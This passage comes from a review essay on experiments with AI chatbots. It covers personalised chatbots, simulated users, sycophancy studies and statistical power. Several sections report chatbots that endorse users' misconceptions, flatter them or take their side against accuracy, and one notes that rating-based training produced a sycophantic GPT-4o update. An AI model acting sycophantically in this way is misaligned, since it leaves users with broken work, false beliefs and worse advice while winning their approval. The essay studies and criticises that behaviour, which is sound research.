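The poor result for prompting is also hard to interpret. For some participants, the prompted model was given only facts such as their age and job, while for others it was given a summary of their profile and past ratings. The prompted model also came in two sizes, and participants rated the larger one 6 points lower, although larger models are usually more capable. There was no large model without a profile for comparison. After the adjustment for length, the prompted model was as likely as the generic one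 to be ranked best, so its short answers may have hurt its results more than the profile did.

None of these measures shows whether the participants ended up better off. They rated and ranked conversations, and they bid for subscriptions that the researchers never sold. Even within the experiment, their stated preferences often didn't match their behaviour. The model they said they preferred was the one they wrote to first, or most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

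### Simulated users

*PRISM-X* also repeated its experiment with simulated users, the usual substitute for real people in this field. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, played each participant, using their demographic details, a description of their values and their instructions for how an AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in the other, after holding its own.

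The simulations reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. This was an easy test, because there were only four models and people clearly preferred two of them. The simulated users who read the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, so they got the order wrong in the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

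They were much worse at predicting what each participant preferred. The table compares them with chance and with how well people's ratings predicted their own rankings. The last column is calculated from the reported rank correlations, ignoring ties.

| Source of the prediction | Identified the person's favourite | Put a pair of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
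| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 40% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

Always guessing that the personal model was the favourite would have been right about 31% of the time. The simulated users that held their own conversations did barely better, despite having a detailed profile of each person.

Some of the simulated users' errors were systematic. Those who held their own conversations ranked the model listed first in their instructions as best in 45% of trials, and the model listed last as best in 7%. Real people only mildly preferred the model on the far right of the screen. The simulated users also talked about blander subjects, such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users resembled one another far more than real people did, especially when the subject was emotional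 wellbeing.

These results matter because researchers have tested many personalisation methods only on simulated users. The method behind the personal model in *PRISM-X* was one of these until *PRISM-X* tested it on real people. A simulation may be an adequate first test of a model trained on pooled ratings, because it only has to reproduce what most people like. A simulation used to test a personal model has to reproduce how one user differs from the others, and GPT-4o was bad at this.

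Such tests can also be circular. If the AI and the simulated user both read the same profile, the AI can score well by catering to the profile, even if the real person wants something else. *PRISM-X* used a common but fairly simple kind of simulation. Newer kinds trained on human behaviour may do better, but researchers would have to check how well these predict individual people before relying on them.

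### Five days of relationship advice

Personalisation might take more than one session to be useful. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied its effects over five days. They preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. The 992 people who completed the trial talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. On one day they explored their boundaries with someone in their life, and on another they planned a difficult conversation.

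The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One kept no information between sessions. The memory-based chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the survey-based chatbot received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work and recent life.

This time participants noticed the personalisation, rating the memory-based and survey-based chatbots as much more personalised than the control group rated theirs (*d* = 0.67 and 0.79). But they felt hardly any closer to them. On a seven-point scale, closeness averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey, compared with 4.16 in the control group. The 95% intervals for the two differences from the control group run from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a large effect is unlikely. Personalisation also made no significant difference to how competent people found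 the chatbot, or to how quickly their ratings of its usefulness rose.

All three ratings rose from day to day in every group, with closeness increasing by about 0.15 points per session. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but everyone had five sessions, so the researchers did not vary exposure. The topic also changed each day, and later topics may have led to better conversations. The trial gives stronger evidence that personalisation did not drive the increase than that exposure did.

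Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they would act on the day's advice. At first, people whose chatbots were personalised with memory gave ratings 0.34 points lower than the control group, and those whose chatbots were personalised with the survey gave ratings 0.39 points lower. By the last day, the survey group's gap had shrunk by roughly half.

The researchers suggest that a chatbot which seems to know things about a new user may come across as presumptuous. That cannot explain the lower rating in the memory group, because the memory-based chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session. But the researchers say in a note that it had the same instructions for personalising its answers as the survey-based chatbot. The wording of those instructions may have made the advice less appealing, regardless of what the chatbot knew.

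People in all groups felt that their conversations grew deeper over the week, and personalisation did not affect this. The transcripts suggest a small difference in how much people disclosed. A language model counted statements in which participants revealed opinions, feelings, experiences or facts about themselves. The count rose faster with the memory-based chatbot and averaged 3.34 over the week, compared with 3.04 in the control group. The difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (*p* = 0.052). Sharing more could lead to better advice or just reduce people's privacy, and the trial did not measure which.

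Over the week, people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady, but the difference from the control group was statistically significant only for experts. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend.

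### Paperclips and over-reliance

After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether personalisation had made people too trusting. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and expected a payment for each one that was physically possible, plus a bonus if the whole list was valid. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Half were meant to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

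People who had used the personalised chatbots did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The estimated increases, out of ten suggestions, were 0.12 with memory (interval about −0.3 to 0.5) and 0.17 with the survey (about −0.2 to 0.6). The memory group did accept more of the good suggestions than the control group, by 0.48 (*p* = 0.027). Accepting more good advice and no more bad advice would be more appropriate reliance. But the result for good suggestions comes from an exploratory analysis without a correction for multiple tests, and the researchers do not report whether the effects on good and bad suggestions differed.

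The task is also a weak test of over-reliance on a personal adviser, because the suggestions were the same for everyone and had nothing to do with relationships. Some of the "impossible" uses are possible. A magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle, so someone who accepted that suggestion may have known it would work rather than relied too much on the chatbot. A closer test would have put mistakes into the relationship advice. The researchers also did not follow up on how the participants' relationships went, so we do not know whether advice from a personalised chatbot was any better for them.

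### A month with and without memory

One longer trial did measure wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They mainly studied relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotions and acting like a friend. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to this behaviour, and added or subtracted it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal or political topics, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not access their past conversations.

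Participants noticed the memory, rating the chatbot's apparent memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to their past conversations and 33.0 when it did not. But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health at the end of the month. It shifted their view of the chatbot slightly away from a tool and towards a friend (by 2.98 points out of 100), and raised their impression that AI is conscious by 4.53 points.

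The chatbot's warmth had larger effects. People rated the warmer versions 7.40 points more engaging and 5.44 points more likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful. Moderately warm versions were the most popular. Even among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warmer version rated it 13.2 points more personalised. Much of what people experience as personal attention may therefore come from a friendly style that is the same for everyone.

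The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Even so, participants with the warmer versions were sadder when their conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was no better than that of people with the colder versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a tiny average benefit within a month.

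This makes the results of shorter experiments harder to interpret. Participants in *PRISM-X* spent less than an hour with the models on average, and both trained models were more relationship-seeking than the others, so part of their advantage might also have disappeared over a few weeks. In the relationship-advice trial, people felt closer to the chatbot each day for five days, but in the longer trial, people in every group felt less and less understood over four weeks.

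### Suiting people in general and suiting one person

An AI can suit most people, and it can suit one person better than an AI made for most people would. The benefit of a personalised model combines the two:

personal − generic = (pooled − generic) + (personal − pooled)

In *PRISM-X*, people rated the personal model 5.8 points higher than the generic one. Of that gain, 4.3 points came from alignment to people in general and 1.5 from alignment to the individual. If the researchers had compared only these two models, they could easily have credited all 5.8 points to personalisation.

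In Bhat and Shi's search missions, too, a robot that learned each person's priorities gained no more trust than one whose priorities started close to the average person's.

How much personalisation can add depends on how much people disagree. Suppose a model can answer in one of two styles, and 80% of people prefer the first. A pooled model that always uses the first style pleases 80 people in 100, so even perfect personalisation could please only 20 more. If people were evenly divided, it could please 50 more. Much of what participants rewarded in *PRISM-X* seems closer to the 80% case. Of the four traits that the researchers scored, being specific rather than full of generalities best predicted a high rating after allowing for length, and few people are likely to prefer generalities.

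A pooled model can also adapt somewhat to individuals, because a question reveals something about the person asking it. Someone who asks how to stay healthy while fasting for Ramadan probably wants a different answer from someone who asks about fasting to lose weight. A model can learn this difference from other people's ratings without knowing who is asking. If participants returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier, the pooled model may already have fitted them quite well.

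The two longer trials more directly isolate the effect of fitting a chatbot to one person, because the chatbots with and without personal information were otherwise almost the same. Their results suggest that giving a chatbot personal information changes some of what people say and feel when they use it, but doesn't make it noticeably more useful to them.

### The case for expecting more

Supporters of personalisation can reply that these trials tested early methods under conditions that gave them little chance to help. *PRISM-X* used small models and did not try to optimise its prompts, and the most capable models would probably make better use of a profile. Akbulut and colleagues assigned the topics, whereas people usually bring chatbots their own problems. They also gave their chatbots only summaries and told them not to speculate about users. A chatbot with access to someone's email and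 calendar would know much more. The researchers make several of these points themselves.

Some users also want personalisation. In *PRISM-X*, the share of participants whose instructions for an AI asked for personalised guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Participants were more comfortable with personalisation based on what they deliberately tell the AI than with personalisation inferred from their behaviour or background. And 92% said their original instructions still reflected what they wanted, so a widespread change in preferences is unlikely to explain why the personal model did so little for them.

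The argument that the trials were too short is less convincing. A chatbot learns more about its user over time, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of memory did not make the chatbot more helpful. An early advantage could also wear off in a longer trial, as it did for the warmer chatbots.

I find the argument about tasks more persuasive. In open-ended conversation, a good general answer is often enough. Personal information should matter more when it changes which answer is right. A chatbot without a record of a user's nut allergy may suggest a dangerous recipe, and one without a record of last week's work on a tax return will make the user explain it again. Researchers could count the unsafe recipes or time how long the tax return takes, but none of these trials included such tasks.

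## When people trust and prefer an AI that serves them worse

The trials of personalised chatbots found little change in how much people benefited. Experiments on sycophancy raise a worse possibility, that people approve of an AI more while it serves them less well. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. People often like a sycophantic model because it closely matches their opinions. If it also leaves them worse off, researchers can't treat high ratings as evidence of benefit.

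### A chatbot that goes along with mistakes

The clearest tests use tasks where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used one chatbot for the first program and another for the second. Before either chatbot answered, a separate language model that had seen the solutions checked the student's question for misconceptions. One chatbot endorsed the misconceptions, and the other corrected them.

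Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not clearly different from zero. The gap of about 45 percentage points has a wide 95% interval, roughly 17 to 72, but even the low end is a substantial loss. Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but they followed bad advice more often with the sycophantic one.

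The students' ratings hardly reflected this. They did not rate the correcting chatbot significantly higher for helpfulness or reliability, although they felt they had improved the program more with it. Only 7 of the 24 described a difference related to agreement. One student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot attributed this to asking uninformed questions.

Two features of the design probably enlarged the gap. The correcting chatbot had help from a model that had the answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot would miss some mistakes. Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to state their own theories, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved similarly when people asked open questions. The result therefore applies best to a user who already has a wrong idea and asks about it.

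### How agreement produces confidence

An AI can mislead people without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains this as a problem of biased examples. Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. They think "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. An AI then shows them 8-10-12.

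If the AI had picked a sequence at random from those the rule allows, 8-10-12 would be strong evidence for the narrower rule. Suppose one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. The example is then ten times as likely under the narrower rule as under the broader one, so a rational person's belief in the narrower rule should rise from 50% to 91%, and a second such example should raise it to 99%. But if the AI chose 8-10-12 because the person had guessed "going up by two", it would have shown the same sequence under either rule. The example would then be no evidence for either rule, so the person's belief should have stayed at 50%.

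Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If an AI fits its examples to each person's guess and people assume the examples are independent, each rational person becomes more certain, but the population gets no closer to the truth on average.

They tested the idea on 557 people, using the 2-4-6 game with the rule "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how likely they thought it was to be right. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

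| How the AI chose new sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People using the ordinary model did about as badly as those using the one told to confirm their guesses. People did best with random examples, even better than with examples chosen to contradict their guesses, perhaps because the choice of contradicting examples still depends on the guess. The random group also lost the most confidence, which was mostly appropriate, since about 70% still had the rule wrong. More of that group left before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed), but the differences between groups are too large for this to explain.

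In a fifth version, the researchers told the AI to praise participants' thinking but gave it no instructions about sequences. In that version, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not seem to be what held people back. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about political conversations in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief talks with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The researchers attributed the change in attitudes to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. If that is right, a chatbot could mislead people much less and still keep much of what they enjoy.

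Batista and Griffiths report no approval ratings. Rathje and colleagues found that their participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, while seeing the disagreeable ones as highly biased. But a more extreme political view doesn't clearly harm the person who holds it, so it is weaker evidence of harm than a broken program or an undiscovered rule.

### Advice about quarrels

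*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured approval and possible harm in the same people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with that judgment. In a third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them.

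| Effect of the sycophantic reply, in scale points | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply (1–7) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
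| Trust in the adviser's ability (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Willingness to ask it again (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

The second experiment again shows that trust and influence are only loosely related. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but a sycophantic reply swayed both groups about equally.

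These are large experiments with consistent results, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from sycophancy. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the instructions for the third experiment told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral chatbot. The measured gap is therefore a sum of two effects:

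sycophantic − critical = (sycophantic − neutral) + (neutral − critical)

Criticism might have made people more apologetic while support changed little. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one in a later experiment with 1,099 people. It found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider their perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. Blame and perspective-taking are not the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism explains much of the gap.

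It is also unclear who was served worse. In the imagined disputes, Reddit's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. In the real conflicts, which the researchers had asked to be ambiguous, nobody knew who was at fault. A woman whose brother had borrowed her car without asking would have heard from the critical chatbot that she was wrong to be angry, and if she then said she intended to apologise, the study would have counted that as a success. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they do not know whether anyone apologised or whether it helped.

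### Three weeks of agreement

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, because agreement could do the most harm there.

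People consistently rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than those with the neutral one. They felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group; *d* = 0.20).

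The difference is small, and the researchers had listed the measure in advance as exploratory. Participants did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them, and the three chatbots did not differ in their effects on emotional wellbeing. We also can't tell from the comparison with the neutral group whether agreement lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that friends seemed less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as understood as their friends did. Their evidence is a correlation between people's own ratings, so it has the same weakness as the earlier correlations between similarity and trust.

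In another of their experiments, 500 participants each had a short conversation with all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them (interval about 50% to 59%), where chance would give 33%. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and for validation (*d* = 0.73), but not significantly higher for practical advice (*d* = 0.07).

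So most of these users liked being understood and did not mistake agreement for better information. Being understood is a real benefit of a conversation, even if it isn't the one an adviser is supposed to provide. Nearly half of the users chose something else, and Park and colleagues' participants leaned slightly towards advisers who recommended against their values.

### When agreement wins no extra approval

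More sycophancy does not always bring higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the benchmark scores of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with people's opinions of them. The baseline had no special instructions, and the others had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people used the AI's feedback to improve two emails they had written.

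| Version | Right answers after repeated challenges | Respect (1–5), compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction (1–5), compared with the accuracy-first version | Improvement in emails (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 0 | 0 | +0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | +0.24 |

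People rated the most accurate version as the least respectful and least satisfying, and trusted it less than the baseline. But they liked the other three versions about equally, so making the baseline more sycophantic brought no measurable gain in approval, even though the strongly sycophantic version gave in to users on almost every question. The baseline already sided with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of benchmark questions where an impartial model would do so about half the time.

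The study shows less about whether the AI people approved of served them worse. The collapse in accuracy was measured on a benchmark, not in the conversations that people rated. Those conversations were about policies with no right answers, so the accurate version had little chance to be more useful. The instructions changed that version's manner as well as its opinions, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

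The writing study had a measurable outcome, the quality of the final emails, and the versions did not differ detectably on it. Compared with the baseline, the accuracy-first version changed quality by 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The average improvement was only 0.30 points, so the interval does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. A language model graded the emails, and complaining about the wrong headphones or a noisy neighbour may have been too easy a task for good criticism to matter.

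Other experiments found that agreement can reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model. Those whose model went along with their factual errors chose to trust it only 58% of the time, and their stated trust fell during the task, while the other participants' trust rose. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. Adapting to a person's opinion raised trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral and lowered it when the chatbot also paid compliments. The second result needs replication, because participants barely noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary chatbot's manner at 4.97 and the neutral one's at 4.81 on a seven-point scale.

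Studies may disagree in large part because people can spot sycophancy in some situations but not others. Someone can catch an AI agreeing with a false claim, but can't check in the same way whether they behaved well in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

People's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot also depends on the kind of sycophancy they see. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots' behaviour. The ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. People who saw more excitement in a chatbot had a better opinion of it, those who saw more obsequiousness had a worse one, and uncritical agreement had mixed associations. The raters were reading other people's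 conversations, and flattery may be harder to recognise when one is its target. The eight-question scale would still be a useful manipulation check, because researchers can use it to measure which of the three their participants noticed.

### Is a sycophantic AI aligned with its user?

One interpretation of these experiments is that the sycophantic AI is aligned by the field's usual measure, user preference, and so the measure is wrong. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people rate highly, and most of the papers Smart and colleagues reviewed treated preferences as a stand-in for values. If people prefer agreement, such training will produce it. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* responding to Cheng and colleagues, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of learning from user preferences.

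In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too sycophantic. Bo and colleagues recount the company's explanation that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

On the second view, sycophancy is a failure of alignment because it does not give users what they would want on reflection. Rehani and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as doing whatever makes someone happy in the short term "regardless of long-term consequences". On this view, ratings were meant only as a guide to what people want, and a sycophantic model exploits the ratings' errors. Batista and Griffiths similarly distinguish aligning AI with "our values" from aligning it with "our views".

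If alignment means only earning good ratings, researchers could never find that an aligned AI had let its user down, so experiments couldn't test whether alignment helps people. But defining alignment as giving users what they want on reflection can let researchers substitute their own wishes for the user's. A man who complains to a chatbot about his boss may want sympathy, know that he is getting it, and still be content with that a year later.

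Much of the dispute goes away once we ask what each AI was aligned to:

| Experiment | What the sycophantic AI matched | What the user was trying to do | Effect on that aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | A theory about the program's faults | Repair the program | Large loss |
| Batista and Griffiths | A guess about the rule | Find the rule | Large loss compared with random examples |
| Cheng and colleagues | The user's view of a quarrel | Not recorded | Unknown |
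| Ibrahim and colleagues | The user's view of a personal problem | Get advice, and perhaps feel understood | Felt more understood; no clear gain in advice |
| Naveed and Fain, emails | The user's opinion of a draft | Write a good email | No detectable loss |

In the first two experiments, the AI matched its user's beliefs and worked against the user's goal. Both sides can accept that description, whether they define alignment as matching the user's beliefs or the user's goal. They disagree about more than the definition only in the case of personal advice, where researchers know what people preferred but not what they hoped to achieve.

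### Measurements that would settle more of it

Before a conversation starts, researchers could ask the person what they want from it. Someone might want comfort, a check on their behaviour, or help saving a friendship. A sycophantic chatbot would fail the people who asked for a check, but not necessarily those who asked for comfort.

Researchers could also ask for the ratings later. Cheng and colleagues collected all their ratings within one session, when participants could judge only the conversation. Six weeks later, participants would know whether they had apologised and how the other person had responded. If users of the sycophantic chatbot still rated its advice more highly than the other group rated theirs, that would support the view that it had given them what they wanted. If they rated it lower, the early ratings would have been a poor guide.

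Letting students make an informed choice would test the same thing faster. Bo and colleagues could have shown students how their two programs performed, told them which chatbot had corrected their mistakes, and asked which chatbot they would use next time. If the second view is right about these students, many who had liked the sycophantic chatbot should switch.

Regret seems the most direct measure of what people want on reflection, but people also regret following good advice that turned out badly through bad luck, so only a difference between randomly assigned groups would be informative. A sycophantic AI may also prevent the regret that would reveal its harm. If it convinces someone that they were right to end a friendship, they may never wish they had apologised. A study of quarrels would therefore need at least one measure that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the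 two people are still in touch or how the other person describes what happened.

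## What small samples can and cannot show

Even a good outcome measure reveals little if too few people take part. In Bhat and Shi's second search experiment, the adaptive robot raised trust but did not significantly improve performance. The published averages show that 24 students were far too few to settle whether it affected performance.

### How precisely 24 people measured performance

Performance averaged 51.60 with the adaptive robot (standard deviation 18.68) and 45.86 with the fixed one (16.20), on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap is 5.74 points. Every student used both robots, so the precision of this figure depends on how much the gap varied from one student to the next. Readers can calculate that variation from the two standard deviations and the correlation *r* between a student's scores in the two missions:

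SD of the gaps = √(18.68² + 16.20² − 2 × *r* × 18.68 × 16.20)

Bhat and Shi do not report *r*. If it was 0.5, the gaps had a standard deviation of 17.6, and *dz* was 5.74 / 17.6, or about 0.33. With 24 people, the 95% interval extends 2.07 standard errors on either side:

5.74 ± 2.07 × 17.6 / √24 = −1.7 to 13.2

The adaptive robot may therefore have lowered people's scores by a point or two, or raised them by 13 points, more than a quarter of what they scored with the fixed robot. "No significant difference" means only that the experiment could not rule out zero effect.

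A rough formula gives the number of people a within-subjects study needs for 80% power:

people needed ≈ (2.8 / *dz*)² + 2

The 2.8 is the sum of two distances, both in standard errors. An estimate has to lie about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to lie another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of samples to give a significant estimate. For the performance gap, the formula gives a sample size of about 75 people. With the 24 who took part, the study had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap of this size.

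The same 24 students were enough to detect a difference in trust, which averaged 0.65 with the adaptive robot and 0.42 with the fixed one, with standard deviations of about 0.20. If the correlation between a student's two trust scores (*r*) was again 0.5, the standardized difference (*dz*) was about 1.15, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.15 to 0.31. Eight or nine students would have given 80% power to detect this gap, or 14 if the two scores were unrelated.

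So whether a sample is large enough depends on the measure. In another example, *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), the researchers calculated that a sample of 25 would clearly support one of their hypotheses only 41% of the time, while power was 90% for how efficient people felt a harder task to be.

The correlation of 0.5 is a convention and the default in G\*Power, a program that many researchers use to plan their samples. Bhat and Shi's first experiment provides a better guide, because its test statistic for performance implies an average correlation of about 0.63 between missions. However, that experiment involved different students, and the robots started with different settings. The table shows how much the assumed correlation matters.

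| Assumed correlation | *dz* | 95% interval for the gap, in points | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | −3.0 to 14.5 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −1.7 to 13.2 | 75 |
| 0.63 | 0.38 | −0.7 to 12.1 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.05 to 11.5 | 47 |

At every correlation in the table, the interval includes both zero and a large gain, and the experiment needed at least about twice as many people. The sample size estimates are also based on the true gap being as large as the observed one. If the true gap were half as large, a study would need nearly 300 people at a correlation of 0.5.

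### Why significant results from small studies are often too large

A significant result from a small study can still be misleading. With 24 people, an effect is significant only if the observed *dz* is at least 2.07 / √24, or 0.42. If the true *dz* were 0.2, the study would have about 15% power, and any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least twice the true effect.

If 100 teams each ran this study, about 15 would get a significant result, and their estimates would average about 0.55, nearly three times the true effect. If only those 15 published, readers would believe that the effect was 0.55. The next team would plan its sample from that figure and recruit 28 people, when detecting the true effect would take about 200. Its power would be about 17%, so the exaggeration would likely continue.

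Published results suggest that small studies exaggerate effects. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) collected effect sizes from 599 papers presented between 2019 and 2023 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Papers with smaller samples tended to report larger effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.29 for comparisons between separate groups and −0.24 for comparisons within the same people. Selective publication would produce this pattern, as would reporting effect sizes only for significant results. But researchers who rightly expect a large effect may recruit fewer people, so the correlation does not show how much of the difference is exaggeration.

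The trust result in the search experiment is fairly safe from this problem, because its *dz* of 1.15 is far above the 0.42 needed for significance. Bo and colleagues' programming experiment, which also had 24 students, is more vulnerable. The correcting chatbot led the sycophantic one by 45 points, with an interval from 17 to 72. With that much uncertainty, a lead of less than about 27 points would not have been significant, so if the true lead were 20 points, any significant lead would have been an overestimate. The result is good evidence that the sycophantic chatbot did harm, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of that harm.

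### More trials per person

The 24 students in the search experiment each visited 40 sites in each of three missions, producing 2,880 trust ratings. The number of ratings makes the study look larger than it is, because they all come from the same 24 people and the claim is about people in general.

More trials help by averaging out luck. They do not average out lasting differences between people. If a person's true gains vary with a variance *B*, luck in a single pair of missions adds a variance *L*, and each of *n* people completes *m* pairs of missions, then

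variance of the average gain = (*B* + *L* / *m*) / *n*

Increasing *m* shrinks only the second term, while increasing *n* shrinks both.

Suppose that half of the variance in the students' performance gaps came from lasting differences between students and half from luck. Even with unlimited missions, the 24 students would give an estimate only as precise as one from 48 students who used each robot once. Power to detect the 5.74-point gap would rise from about 33% to at most about 58%. Extra missions would be as good as extra people only if luck explained nearly all the variation.

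Bhat and Shi averaged each student's 40 ratings before comparing the robots, which avoids the hostage study's mistake of treating every rating as if it came from a different person.

### Testing many outcomes at once

A test with the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If a study runs *k* independent tests and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is

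1 − 0.95^*k*

This formula gives the 30% chance for Bhat and Shi's seven main outcomes, and it gives 46% for twelve. Outcomes in the same study usually overlap, which lowers the chance. For example, three of the seven were trust scores, and a student who happened to rate one robot highly on the first would probably rate it highly on the others too.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With seven outcomes, the threshold drops to about 0.007. The one significant result in Experiment 1, the lower willingness to rely on the adaptive robot, had a *p*-value of 0.031, so it is no longer significant. Bhat and Shi used the correction when they compared pairs of robots on a single outcome, but that does not account for testing seven outcomes. In Experiment 2, six of the seven outcomes had *p*-values below 0.001 and remain significant.

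Bhat and Shi also tested the five workload questions separately, which brings the total to twelve tests. Two of these questions produced the findings that students believed they performed better with the adaptive robot (*p* = 0.008) and felt less frustrated (*p* = 0.007). The Bonferroni threshold for twelve tests is 0.004, so neither finding is significant after correction.

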